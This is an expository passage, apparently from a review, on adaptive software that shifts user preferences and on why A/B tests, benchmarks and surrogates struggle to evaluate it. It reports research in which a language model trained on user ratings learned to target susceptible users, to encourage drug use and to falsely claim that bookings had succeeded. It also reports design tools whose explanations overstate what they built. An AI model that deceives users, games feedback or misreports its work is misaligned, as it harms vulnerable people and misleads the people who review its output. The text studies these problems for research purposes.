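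Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simplified case, in which users can switch from one set of preferences to another but cannot switch back. If the system's long-run average signal is higher after the change than the best it could achieve without the change, the optimal policy over a long enough horizon is to cause the change. In the example, the average is eight after the change and five without it.

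A longer horizon can also discourage harmful influence. Suppose a steady policy brings five sessions every week. A false alarm about a bank account brings nine this week, but users then lose trust and open the app only twice a week. The false alarm does better over a one-week horizon, but over ten weeks it brings only 27 sessions against 50. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon reliably removes the incentive to influence users. A short horizon rules out slow methods of influence but leaves out delayed costs. Lengthening it brings those costs into the calculation, but also makes slow methods worthwhile.

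The investing policy is hard to find even for a system that would prefer it, because the system has to try it on enough people and continue into the fourth week, although the totals look worse for the first three. A company that judges each new version after a week or two would drop it. Simulated users could make the search easier. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a model to predict how a particular user will react to a video, such as by liking, sharing or disliking it. A recommender can then propose several videos for the same user history and learn from the predicted reactions without showing the videos to anyone. The reward comes from reactions to the proposed videos, so this is not evidence that recommenders have learned to change tastes. It does make the last premise more plausible, because a simulator that also predicted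 how tastes develop would let an optimiser test months of influence in advance.

### Why a short horizon may not remove the incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) show in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that a company can fail to prevent such influence even by scoring its system only on this week's sessions. As in performative prediction, a system judged on how well it predicts clicks can do better by making its users more predictable. The incentive to change users exists whenever doing so improves the score, but it stays hidden as long as the learning algorithm does not respond to it. A seemingly harmless change to the algorithm can make it respond.

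They tested this with a game in which a program repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowers the program's score by half a point now and raises it by one point in the next round.

| Reward this round | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

A program that maximises only its score in the current round should always defect, since defecting scores half a point more in either row, and a basic learning algorithm did so. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common technique that trains many programs in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, although each one still learned only from its current reward. Programs that happened to cooperate started the next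 round in a better position, so they scored higher and were more likely to survive.

The same could happen with the budgeting app. Suppose the company runs 20 versions, each trained only on the current week's sessions, and every ten weeks copies the version with the most sessions in the latest week. A version that has by chance learned the investing policy then has eight sessions per user, against five for the steady one. The company copies it, so selection between versions favours a policy that increases sessions over several weeks, even though training counts only the current week. Product teams may create a similar effect by hand when they keep whichever design has the most active users after a few months.

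The same behaviour can arise without selection between programs. Krueger and colleagues also tested Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, with all weight on future rewards set to zero. In three of five runs, the program kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its last action, so it mostly received a reward of 0 when it cooperated and −0.5 when it defected. Its estimate of the value of cooperating therefore included a benefit that came from the previous action.

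The team next simulated a news recommender in which seeing an article increased a user's interest in similar ones, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. It caused no extra change among recommenders with an accuracy below 60%.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving each program to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another program would receive any later benefit of its actions. This largely worked in the simple games but not in the news simulation. The team deliberately kept all of these environments simple and built the possibility of influence into them. The experiments show that setting a short horizon does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but they do not measure how often commercial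 systems influence users in this way.

### Training that targets a few susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what language models learn from the ratings of users whom they can influence. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations, and the team repeatedly trained the model to produce more of the highly rated answers. They did this in four settings:

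- Users in therapy-style chats described urges, such as taking drugs, and gave good ratings for support. The model learned to encourage them.
- Users wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and they gave bad ratings if the model mentioned the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to cast doubt on the trip.
- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience at first and gave later answers higher ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead.
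- Users asked about politics in a way that revealed their opinions. The model learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

The ratings rewarded harmful answers by design, so the direction of these changes is not surprising. More surprisingly, the model learned to give such answers within a few rounds of training, though its behaviour in most settings was almost entirely harmless at the start. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters changed in the same way.

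Most people do not praise a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users susceptible and the rest preferring good advice. The model learned to recognise the susceptible users from their descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them. These descriptions suggested that the users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the team found the same effect when the descriptions did not reveal this.

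A model can raise its average rating by targeting susceptible users, as a calculation with invented ratings shows. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and rate encouragement +1 and caution −1, while all other users do the opposite. If the model urges caution to everyone, its average rating is 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. If it encourages the susceptible users and cautions the rest, the average is 1.00. An A/B test would show a small improvement, although one user in fifty would receive dangerous advice. The targeting model also scored no differently from the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

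Two attempts to prevent the harm had limited success. Adding ordinary safety examples reduced it only slightly, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying that bookings had succeeded and instead steered more people away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

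Most of these behaviours are manipulation rather than preference shift. The experiment with undecided users comes closest to preference shift, because the model influenced what people did and so how they later rated it, but those conversations had only two turns. When the team extended the horizon to up to ten steps, training became unstable and produced no significantly greater harm than the short conversations did. The study is therefore good evidence that training can teach a model to exploit a susceptible minority, but not that models learn to change people gradually over months.

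Later studies cover parts of the question. El and Zou found that other models also learned deceptive ways to win over simulated audiences, though less consistently. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* used reactions from real people and found a similar bias, in which the reward model sometimes penalised justified refusals because users seldom add a "Love" reaction to a refusal. Neither study repeated the targeting experiment with real users, which Williams and colleagues say would be very costly and might be unethical.

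### Whose preferences count

If software changes what people want, "serving the user's preferences" no longer has a single meaning. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might instead calm her worries about her health until she is content with her diet, an outcome that would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

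Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible answers to the question of whose preferences a system should serve.

| Preferences that count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those the user has at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Those the user has at the end | Ignores objections from earlier on |
| Those the user had at the start | Can prevent people from changing their minds |
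| Those the user would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences |
| Current ones, with any influence forbidden | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Current ones, looking only one step ahead | Still allows clickbait and similar tricks |
| One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| All sets the user could come to have | Often allows no action at all |

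A hypothetical user, Bob, illustrates the problem with counting preferences moment by moment. Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories and rates the first one −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one +100. If a system adds up his ratings, the second theory cancels the loss from the first, and each one after that raises the total.

Following Bob's original preferences would protect him here. But if he believes in conspiracies at the start, the same rule requires the system to keep him believing in them, even if he later loses interest. Following a person's original preferences can also make them miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would dislike being one. An assistant that serves his original ambition would turn him into a poet and keep encouraging him after he had come to hate it.

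Nobody can observe the preferences that people would have had without the system, so developers who want to use them must estimate them. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a model on past interactions to predict how users' preferences would develop under different recommenders. Developers can then treat some shifts as safe, such as those that would have happened anyway, and penalise recommenders that cause shifts beyond these. The method worked in simulations. For the budgeting app, it would have to estimate how a user's attitude to money would have developed without the app. The shifts that would have happened anyway might also include bad ones, such as growing indifference to debt.

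In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues propose the most cautious rule in the table. A system may act only if

value of the policy ≥ value of doing nothing

by the standards of every set of preferences the user could come to have. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that no other policy improves on for one set without making things worse for another. A short lesson on how interest builds up would probably pass, because hardly any version of the user would regret it. A streak that makes her anxious about missing a day would fail if her earlier self objected. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes.

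This analysis assumes that the system knows all these preferences and how they change. Real software would have to estimate them, but Carroll and colleagues point out that earlier and later selves would still disagree even if the system had perfect knowledge.

### Education and consent

The main objection to forbidding preference shifts is that people often want to change. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that influence may be the main benefit of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. A good personal finance course should leave some people caring more about their pensions and less about new cars. Krueger and colleagues do not want to prevent changes caused by good arguments or evidence. They distinguish removing a system's incentive to change preferences from giving it an incentive to preserve them. An incentive to preserve preferences could lead the system to keep people from learning.

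One reply is that software may change preferences by informing people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts that this applies to people who discover more about what they want, but argues that it does not apply to genuine changes in values. Someone who comes to value security over adventure may know no more than before, in which case neither preference is better informed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) finds similar difficulties with moral judgements that drift over time. Some of the drift may reflect real reconsideration and some may be noise, and developers would need to tell them apart before deciding which answers to follow.

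Another reply relies on consent. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that people often agree to having their preferences changed, so a system should learn their meta-preferences, or what they want to want. The woman saving for a deposit might welcome an app that makes her enjoy cooking at home and reject one that makes her enjoy checking her balance. The argument fits many ordinary cases, such as students enrolling in courses and patients going to therapists. But an app can influence meta-preferences too. After a year of streaks, the woman might say she is glad the app made her check her balance every day.

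Asking her before the change avoids that circularity, but she may not yet be able to judge what she would come to value, which is often why people take a course. The session data cannot settle the question, because the budgeting lessons and the alarming comparisons produced identical numbers. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their formal examples, where a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. They hope that acceptable compromises are possible even without a general theory, because people help one another without one. However, their analysis considers systems designed solely for the user's benefit, whereas a company that earns more when people open its app more often has a financial reason to regard the changes it causes as education.

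## Why adaptive software is hard to evaluate

A company that sees the changes it causes in users as education should be able to show that those users are better off. It could run an A/B test on ordinary software, but adaptive software makes this harder in three ways. Each user may have a different version, so there is no fixed product to test. The software and its users keep changing, so this month's result may not hold next month. And the company often judges success by the same number that the software optimises.

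### Software without a fixed version

Interface researchers usually build a prototype, stop changing it and test it on people. Hartmann (2026), in *The Systems Paper is Dead. Long Live the Systems Paper*, asks what happens when coding agents can rewrite the prototype during the test, for example whenever a participant seems confused. Consent becomes difficult because neither the researchers nor the participants know in advance what the software will generate. Participants are also hard to compare because they all end up with different interfaces, and nobody can repeat the study exactly because the software never generates the same interfaces again.

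Suppose 20 people try the budgeting app for three months and 14 of them save more than before. If they all had the same home screen, the company would have learnt something about that screen. But if the app gave each person a different screen, the company has tested each one on only one person, and cannot tell whether that person saved more because of the screen or because they were already determined to save.

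A milder form of the problem affects any product whose output varies. In *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab*, Park, Dillmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed four of their own laboratory studies, which covered voice assistants for cars and image generators for designers. They warn that researchers may mistake random variation in a model's output for a flaw in the interface. Researchers often address this by generating the outputs beforehand and showing every participant the same ones. This makes participants comparable, but in a study of adaptive software it would remove the adaptation being tested.

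Hartmann suggests that researchers may have to evaluate the generator instead of the interfaces it produces, but he doesn't say how. One approach is to sample its output. Researchers could have the generator write screens for many users and tasks, then measure how often the screens work and how bad the failures are. An average alone would be misleading, because each user sees many screens. If the budgeting app generates a new home screen every day, and 95% of these screens show the right balance, a user's chance of seeing no wrong balance in 30 days is 0.95^30, or about 21%, assuming the errors are independent.

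### Benchmarks and automatic judges

*EVOGENUI-BENCH* (Peng, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of reliability. In each of its 150 tasks, a language model builds a web interface and then revises it four times as the user asks for more. A third of the tasks involve presenting information, a third interactive tools, and a third outside data that the interface must read or change. After each request, a program opens the interface in a browser and operates it. A second language model then judges whether the page is readable, whether old and new functions work, and whether the first model's description of its work matches the result. It checks these against a list of requirements that the first model never sees.

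The best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 74.9% of the individual steps but completed all five steps in 37.3% of the tasks. The averages for all eight models were 42.7% and 11.8%. In 58 of 110 sampled cases where a model passed one step and failed the next, the model damaged something that had worked before. Newer models may do better. Users in this benchmark request every change, so the benchmark does not test whether software can tell when a change is needed.

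Three people who had not written the paper checked 240 of the automatic judge's verdicts, and the judge matched their majority decision in 86.7% of cases. In another test of 240 cases, half of which deserved to pass, the team removed one kind of evidence at a time.

| Evidence available to the judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Everything | 87.5% |
| No screenshot | 78.3% |
| No source code | 67.5% |
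| No list of hidden requirements | 63.8% |
| No record of operating the interface | 55.0% |

Without a record of operating the interface, the judge did little better than chance. For example, a model built a drone simulator with sliders, a button to test a gust of wind, and pass/fail badges. It looked finished, but the simulated drone responded to the gust in the same way whatever settings the user chose.

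A generator's score on the benchmark can also vary by chance. Qwen3.6-Plus passed between 39.7% and 46.4% of the steps in three runs. That 6.7-point range is wider than the 2.3-point gap between Qwen3.6-Plus and the next model in the main results, so a single run is not enough to rank them.

A single automatic judge also gives only one assessment, while users often disagree about design. *Beyond a Single Judge* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the judge with a panel of five simulated users. A language model plays people with different personalities, ages and technical skills, using a stock of earlier answers to keep each one consistent. They rate a screenshot separately, read one another's reasons, and revise their ratings. The method then averages the ratings, giving more weight to panellists who know the subject or resemble the intended users.

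The team compared the panel with human raters on 7,000 screenshots, each scored by five people. A single automatic judgement correlated at 0.716 with the average human score, where 1 would be a perfect match. Averaging the results of five differently worded prompts raised the correlation to 0.789, and the panel reached 0.922. Simulated users with more and less technical skill ranked the 14 models similarly overall, with a rank correlation of 0.846, but agreed less on how much control the interfaces gave them, at 0.70. Since these groups are simulated, real users may not divide in the same way.

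The language model behind the panel, Claude Opus 4.6, had also written some of the pages. Its pages came seventh of 14, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. A more serious limitation is that the people and the panel both rated still images, so their close agreement is not evidence that a button works. The drone simulator might have scored well if judged from a still image.

Many tools also explain their designs, and a busy employee may approve a change after reading only the explanation. *Design Theater* (Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such explanations are true. Five tools, including ChatGPT and Claude, each built 24 interfaces. Human raters listed every checkable claim in the explanations, such as "keyboard-navigable tabs", and scored it 1 if the interface fully implemented it, 0.5 if partly, and 0 if not at all. The average score was 0.75 overall and 0.66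 for tasks that depended on interaction. The paper interprets the overall score as roughly 25% of the reasoning not being implemented, but the tools would also score 0.75 if they implemented half of their claims fully and the other half partly.

The raters also checked whether each interface followed two principles of good design that its task implied but did not state. On the interactive tasks, these principles included letting users undo mistakes and showing them what the system is doing. ChatGPT followed 6 of the 16 principles for these tasks, three tools followed one each, and Firebase Studio followed none. The tools had to work without the ready-made components that some of them normally use, which may have lowered these scores. Two raters judged each item independently before resolving their differences. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect,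 was 0.70 for the promises and 0.90 for the principles.

All three evaluations can reject a broken or badly designed screen before users see it, but measuring whether people achieve more with the screen still requires a test with users.

### Short tests and changing users

Companies usually keep such tests short. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 26 experts from online platforms and universities, reports that a typical test lasts three days to three months. Meta's tests of its chat characters lasted seven days.

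Users' initial response to a change may differ from their later response. In a novelty effect, people try something because it is new and then lose interest. A change to badges at Pinterest, for example, raised the number of daily users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% in the long run. The opposite is a primacy effect, where experienced users work more slowly until they have learnt a new layout, so a good change looks bad at first.

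With software that changes every week, novelty may never wear off. Suppose each weekly redesign of the budgeting app raises sessions by 7% for one week and then has no effect. Every one-week test would show a gain of 7%. After 26 redesigns, a company that multiplied these gains would expect nearly six times as many sessions as at the start (1.07^26 = 5.8). But sessions would be only 7% higher, because only the latest redesign would still be new.

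Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, studied puzzling test results at Microsoft and concluded that most suspected novelty and primacy effects were statistical illusions. The first day of a test has few users, so its result can be far from the true effect. In a 21-day test of two identical versions, the first day's result has a 67% chance of lying outside the range that would contain 95% of final results. As more data arrive, the running average moves back towards zero, which can be mistaken for a real trend. Software that ended each test on the first promising day would adopt many changes that have no effect.

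Running a test for longer usually makes its result more precise, but Kohavi and colleagues found an exception. For sessions per user, the margin of error hardly shrank over a month, because growing differences between users nearly cancelled the benefit of the extra data. More precision requires more users on each day of the test. This matters for the budgeting app, because an app that divides its users among many versions can't make up for small groups by running the test for longer.

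Earlier tests can also affect later ones. Users in one 47-day experiment on Microsoft's search engine Bing still behaved differently for about three weeks after it ended. In another case, a fault gave users such a bad experience that their behaviour had not fully recovered after three months. Microsoft responded by reassigning users for each experiment, which spreads the lasting effects evenly over both groups. This makes the comparison fair, but with adaptive software the result applies only to people who have used the same earlier versions. A screen that works well for someone after a year of streaks and reminders may fail with a new user.

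### When the two groups learn from each other

An A/B test assumes that what happens in one group does not affect the other. This assumption fails if both versions learn from a shared pool of data. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias and report it in a large field experiment on a recommender with users around the world. The new version showed people more recent content, and users of the old version also began to consume more recent content, although their algorithm had not changed. The experiment assigned whole countries to one version or the other to limit the influence of friends, so the shared data are the likely explanation.

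This bias can make the worse version win. The budgeting app's choice between a spending chart, which 30% of users would tap, and a savings target, which 40% would tap, provides an example. Version A always shows whichever has done better so far. Version B does the same 90% of the time but picks at random for the other 10%. After an unlucky start in which the chart does better by chance, the long-run results are:

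| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Each version learns only from its own users | 30% | 39.5% |
| Both versions learn from all users | 40% | 39.5% |

On its own, version A shows the chart forever. In a test with shared data, it learns from version B's random choices that the target is better, and benefits without using any of its own showings on the weaker option. A scores better in the test, so the company drops B. Without B's random choices, nothing will correct the mistake the next time a good design has an unlucky start.

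Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, prove that a test can favour the worse of two standard bandit algorithms when they share data. Sharing data reverses the expected result if the worse algorithm is worse because it explores too little, but the test still picks the right winner if it explores too much. In the reversed case, the true difference grows in proportion to the length of the test, while the measured difference grows only with the logarithm of that length, so a large difference also looks small.

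Giving each version its own data removes the bias, but then each has less to learn from, and the company has to train and store everything twice. The company could instead give all users one version this week and the other next week, but users may act next week on suggestions they saw this week, and the weeks may differ for other reasons, such as payday. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes a weighted training method that takes account of how likely each piece of data was to come from either version.

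Li and colleagues suggest a simpler check for companies that release changes in stages. If overall results get worse as more users get the apparent winner, the test has probably picked the wrong version. The check is based on bandit theory and does not measure the size of the error.

### False winners

Generating another version now costs very little, but each extra test is another chance to be fooled. Suppose the budgeting app creates 200 designs, none of which has any effect on sessions. It tests each one against the current design, and adopts a design if chance alone would produce such a good result no more than 5% of the time. This is a one-sided test at the 5% level. The average number of winners is

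200 × 0.05 = 10

Suppose a company's adaptive software tests 200 changes, none of which has any effect, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. On average, ten changes will appear to work. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^200, or more than 99.99%. The company could report ten successful experiments, each of which met an ordinary statistical standard, even though its software had achieved nothing.

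Now suppose the app also tests 20 designs that do raise sessions, each with an 80% chance of passing. On average, 16 of these pass alongside the ten false winners, so about 38% of all winners are useless. Good ideas are scarce in practice too. Kohavi and colleagues report that only about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the measure they were meant to improve.

Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of designs gives a stricter threshold of 0.025%, which reduces the expected number of false winners from ten to 0.05. But each test then needs about three times as many users to keep an 80% chance of detecting a good design. The company could instead test each winner again on new users. At the original 5% threshold, an average of 0.5 false winners and 12.8 good designs would pass both tests. The makers of the web-design system Ascend did something similar when they retested the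 best page from their evolutionary search.

These corrections reduce mistakes about whether a design raises sessions, but one that raises them by alarming people about money would still pass every test.

### Judging a new version from old logs

A company can avoid some tests by using its logs to estimate how a new version would have performed. Statisticians call this off-policy evaluation, where a policy is a rule for choosing what to show. The standard method is inverse-propensity weighting:

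estimated result of the new policy = (1/n) × sum over all n logged showings of [result × (chance that the new policy shows this screen) / (chance that the old policy showed it)]

The fraction gives more weight to screens that the new policy would show more often than the old one did. Suppose the old version of the budgeting app showed the spending chart 80% of the time and the savings target 20%. The new version would show the chart 10% of the time and the target 90%. The company has logged 100 showings.

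| | Showings | Taps | Weight | Weighted taps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending chart | 80 | 24 | 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 | 3 |
| Savings target | 20 | 8 | 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 | 36 |
| Total | 100 | 32 | | 39 |

The old version got taps from 32% of showings, and the estimate for the new one is 39%. The company obtained this estimate without showing the new version to anyone, but the estimate depends heavily on the 20 people who saw the savings target. If ten of them had tapped it instead of eight, the estimate would be 48%.

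As with the exposure corrections for recommenders, weighting cannot help with a design that the old version never showed. Suppose the new policy shows the savings target half of the time and a newly generated savings game the other half. The old policy had zero chance of showing the game, so calculating the game's weight would require division by zero. In practice, the log contains no showings of the game, so the formula leaves it out. The target contributes 8 × 0.5/0.2 = 20 weighted taps, which gives an estimate of 20%, as if nobody would tap the game. The true figure could be anywhere from 20% to 70%, with 70% reached if everybody taps it.

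Software that writes a new screen for each user is almost always in this position. The company can try to predict the response to a new screen from similar older ones, but the prediction depends on what counts as similar. A savings game has the same subject as a savings target but works like a slot machine. The formula also requires the company to know how likely the old version was to show each screen. A bandit algorithm can record these probabilities, but a language model that composes a whole page doesn't choose from a short list of options whose probabilities could be recorded.

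Even where the formula works, it estimates only how people who used the old version would immediately respond to the new one. If using the new version for months would change their habits, the old logs contain no record of that change.

### The fault that raised Bing's revenue

A fair test with enough users can still give the wrong answer if it measures the wrong thing. Kohavi and colleagues describe an experiment in which a fault made Bing show very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, and Bing's management used both measures to judge progress. People searched again because they had not found what they wanted, and clicked on more advertisements because the advertisements were now more useful than the results.

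Kohavi and colleagues divide the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

Suppose 1,000 users each have ten sessions a month with two queries per session, for a total of 20,000 queries. If the fault raises queries per session to 2.2, the total rises to 22,000. If frustrated users later cut back to eight sessions a month, it falls to 17,600. A short test would show only the rise. In a later experiment, Bing deliberately made its results worse. Sigerson and colleagues report that people put more effort into each task, then gradually came back less often.

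For search engines, Kohavi and colleagues recommend increasing sessions per user, because satisfied people return, and reducing queries per session as long as people still find their answer. Sessions per user is misleading for the budgeting app, which can create sessions with reminders and streaks. It works better for a search engine because people mostly use one when they have a question of their own, and can easily switch to a competitor. How well a measure works therefore depends on how the software can influence it.

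Changes to software can also alter how its use is measured. When Microsoft added code that ran each time somebody clicked on a search result, pages became slightly slower, yet recorded clicks went up. Some browsers had been cancelling the message that reports a click as soon as the user left the page, and the delay gave more of these messages time to arrive. Hartmann notes that generated interfaces can generate their own instrumentation, the code that records what users do. If an agent rewrites a screen and its recording code together, the company may mistake a change in recording for a change in users' behaviour.

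An implausibly good result can be real. In the book *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi describes a new layout for ad titles on Bing. It set off an alarm for suspiciously high revenue, but the 12% increase was real, and the main measures of user experience did not suffer much. Bing could tell this increase from one caused by a fault only because it measured something besides revenue.

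### Combined scores

Many companies therefore use an overall evaluation criterion, a single number that decides whether a change has succeeded. It often combines several measures. The budgeting app might combine sessions with the share of users who reach their monthly savings target, assuming that users connect their savings accounts. Suppose a redesign raises sessions by 12% and lowers that share by 4%. The verdict depends on the weights:

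equal weights: 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 4 = +4

20% for sessions, 80% for savings: 0.2 × 12 − 0.8 × 4 = −0.8

The same redesign succeeds under one set of weights and fails under the other. No experiment can determine the right weights, because they express how much the company cares about each result. Software that optimises the combined score will also tend to raise whichever part is easiest to raise, and sessions respond much faster than savings.

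Adding more measures helps only if they fail in different ways, and the measures in OpenAI's test of the GPT-4o update failed in the same way. In Bing's case, the same fault raised both queries and revenue, so averaging them would have made the fault look like a success.

### Long-running holdout groups

A holdout group is a random set of users who do not receive a change, or any changes, for months or years. Comparing them with everyone else can reveal effects that short tests miss. Facebook gave one group a feed with fewer of the ranking rules that penalise low-quality content such as clickbait. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, and saw about 0.4% more posts and other items. After two years, they were less active than other users. There was a similar reversal when YouTube ranked sensational videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three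 months it had risen above that of the holdout group.

If software changes itself every week for half a year, comparing it with a holdout group that keeps the original version can show whether the changes helped overall, but not which of the 26 versions was responsible. If the software keeps changing, the result also describes versions that no longer exist.

Small companies may have too few users for a holdout to be informative. Suppose the budgeting app has 5,000 users, keeps 5% of them on the original version, and finds that monthly savings typically differ from the average by £300. The margin of error for the difference between the groups is then about £38 a month, which could hide a substantial benefit or harm. With 100,000 users it would be about £9. Holdout users also go without real improvements. A company can't leave them with a known security hole for the sake of an experiment, but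 each repair makes their version less like the original.

Running a holdout for longer doesn't fix a poor measure. Facebook and YouTube both found that low-quality content eventually reduced activity, but activity is itself a measure of engagement. If streaks made people open the budgeting app every day for years, a two-year holdout that measured sessions would count the streaks as a lasting success. Asking users whether they are glad of the change may also be unreliable, because the software may have altered the preferences by which they judge it. A holdout can show that users with and without the change now want different things, but it can't establish whose preferences are right.

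### Short-term stand-ins for long-term results

Companies that cannot wait for long-term results try to predict them. A surrogate is a short-term measure that stands in for a later outcome, and a surrogate index combines several surrogates into one prediction. Suppose past data show that users with one more weekly session save £14 more a month. If a new screen leads users to add two weekly sessions, the predicted increase in savings is £28 a month.

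According to *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026), this approach usually relies on two assumptions. Surrogacy means the relationship between the short-term measure and the outcome is the same with and without the change. It fails if the new screen attracts the extra sessions with a streak unrelated to saving, in which case the true gain may be zero. Comparability means the relationship in the past data still holds in the new experiment. It fails if the company estimated the £14 figure from people who downloaded the app on their own initiative but applies it to people who came through an advertisement.

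Both assumptions are less likely to hold for adaptive software, because it keeps producing kinds of screens that the past data do not cover. If it also optimises the surrogate, Goodhart's law applies.

Experience from industry is more encouraging. The experts consulted by Sigerson and colleagues largely agreed that long-term effects rarely have the opposite sign to short-term ones, and thought that published research exaggerates such reversals because they make interesting stories. In an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The experts also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the short-term effect on the long-term measure. They preferred it partly because colleagues distrust a complicated index when nobody can explain why it moved.

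These findings are a good reason not to dismiss every short test, but they mostly concern platforms' own measures of success, such as daily users and revenue. Agreement between two-week and two-month viewing figures does not show that viewing is good for people. The exceptions the experts named were changes to content quality, aggressive charging in games, and prices. In the first two, a company can gain immediately from something users later regret. A budgeting app that redesigns itself to attract more visits could easily do the same.

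Surrogates based on past usage data can also fail through the causal variant of Goodhart's law, because people who use a product a lot differ from those who don't. At the music service Pandora, researchers compared estimates from past usage data with the results of a 21-month experiment on the amount of advertising. The estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign, even after elaborate statistical corrections.

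Surrogates learned from past experiments avoid much of this bias, but they require many long experiments, which few platforms have. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment. They also list as an unsolved problem how to evaluate changes that continue to evolve, which include nearly all changes in adaptive software.

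## Ways to keep adaptation tied to users' goals

A company that cannot test every version of its software can still protect users by collecting better evidence of their goals, letting them control changes, restricting what the software may alter, or optimising less hard.

### Asking users and designers

The budgeting company cannot use session logs to tell the planner from the worrier, however long it collects them. Asking users would help, but many people cannot say what they want from a screen until they have seen it, and by then it may look too finished to question. In *Elicitive User Interfaces*, Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026) showed ten people AI-generated interfaces and asked what they would change. The participants made 332 requests, but often said that a polished screen kept them from considering changes. One took shadows and rounded corners as signs of a finished product, and also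 worried that if he asked for one small change, the system would redesign everything.

The team's prototype, DITTO, builds questions into the interface. After generating a screen, it lists the decisions it made without instructions, such as the order of items or an assumed budget. It drops any that the user specified or a clear convention settles, and marks others on the screen. A light tint might mark a weekly budget as a guess, which the user can correct there. Other marks offer alternative layouts or leave a slot empty. DITTO can also show a rough sketch first, because people feel freer to change something unfinished.

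Twelve people used DITTO for learning, writing and planning, and acted on 139 of the 330 marks they saw (42%). They said that 63% of the preferences they rated had come to mind only when they saw the mark. This suggests that marks draw out wishes that would not appear in a log, but the marks may also shape those wishes. People picked one of the alternatives on offer in 79% of the choices they made at marks, so whoever generates the alternatives strongly influences the answers. The choices did not seem to carry over between tasks, though the study had only six pairs of comparable decisions. For example, one participant chose a weekly calendar for one page and a list of badges for the next.

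Participants rated the marks they ignored about as welcome as the ones they used (3.97 and 3.98 out of 5). Some had looked at the alternatives and decided they preferred what they had. A company that optimised the response rate would miss this benefit and favour marks that interrupt people. Those marks got a response 50% of the time, compared with 37% for quieter ones. Kim and colleagues did not compare DITTO with a system that asks no questions, or test whether the resulting screens helped people with their tasks. Most of DITTO's questions are also about the screen. To learn that a user is saving for a deposit, the budgeting app would have to ask her about it, and ask again when her circumstances change.

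User complaints are another source of evidence but, as PostHog warned, they can be too vague for an agent to act on. Wei, Ebrahimi Pourasad and Maalej (2026), in *LikeThis! Empowering App Users to Submit UI Improvement Suggestions Instead of Complaints*, let users turn a complaint into a proposal. The user uploads a screenshot and describes the problem. A language model writes three possible solutions, an image model redraws the screen for each, and the user sends the developers the one they prefer. For example, someone who keeps calling people by accident while typing a number can choose between a confirmation message and a slider.

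Fifteen people tried this on ten real apps. In 63 of 72 attempts, they rated the suggestion they chose as mostly or very accurate, and in four they rejected all three suggestions. Five developers then assessed the 68 submitted reports, first without the redrawn screen and then with it. The share they could act on directly rose from 59% to 71%, and the share that left them not knowing what to do fell from 19% to 4%. Since the developers always saw the complaint without the redrawn screen first, part of the gain may come from considering the same problem twice. One developer pointed out that the suggestions covered a single screen, while the real fix sometimes belonged two steps earlier. The method also misses problems that users do not mind, such as the balance alerts that reassure the worried user.

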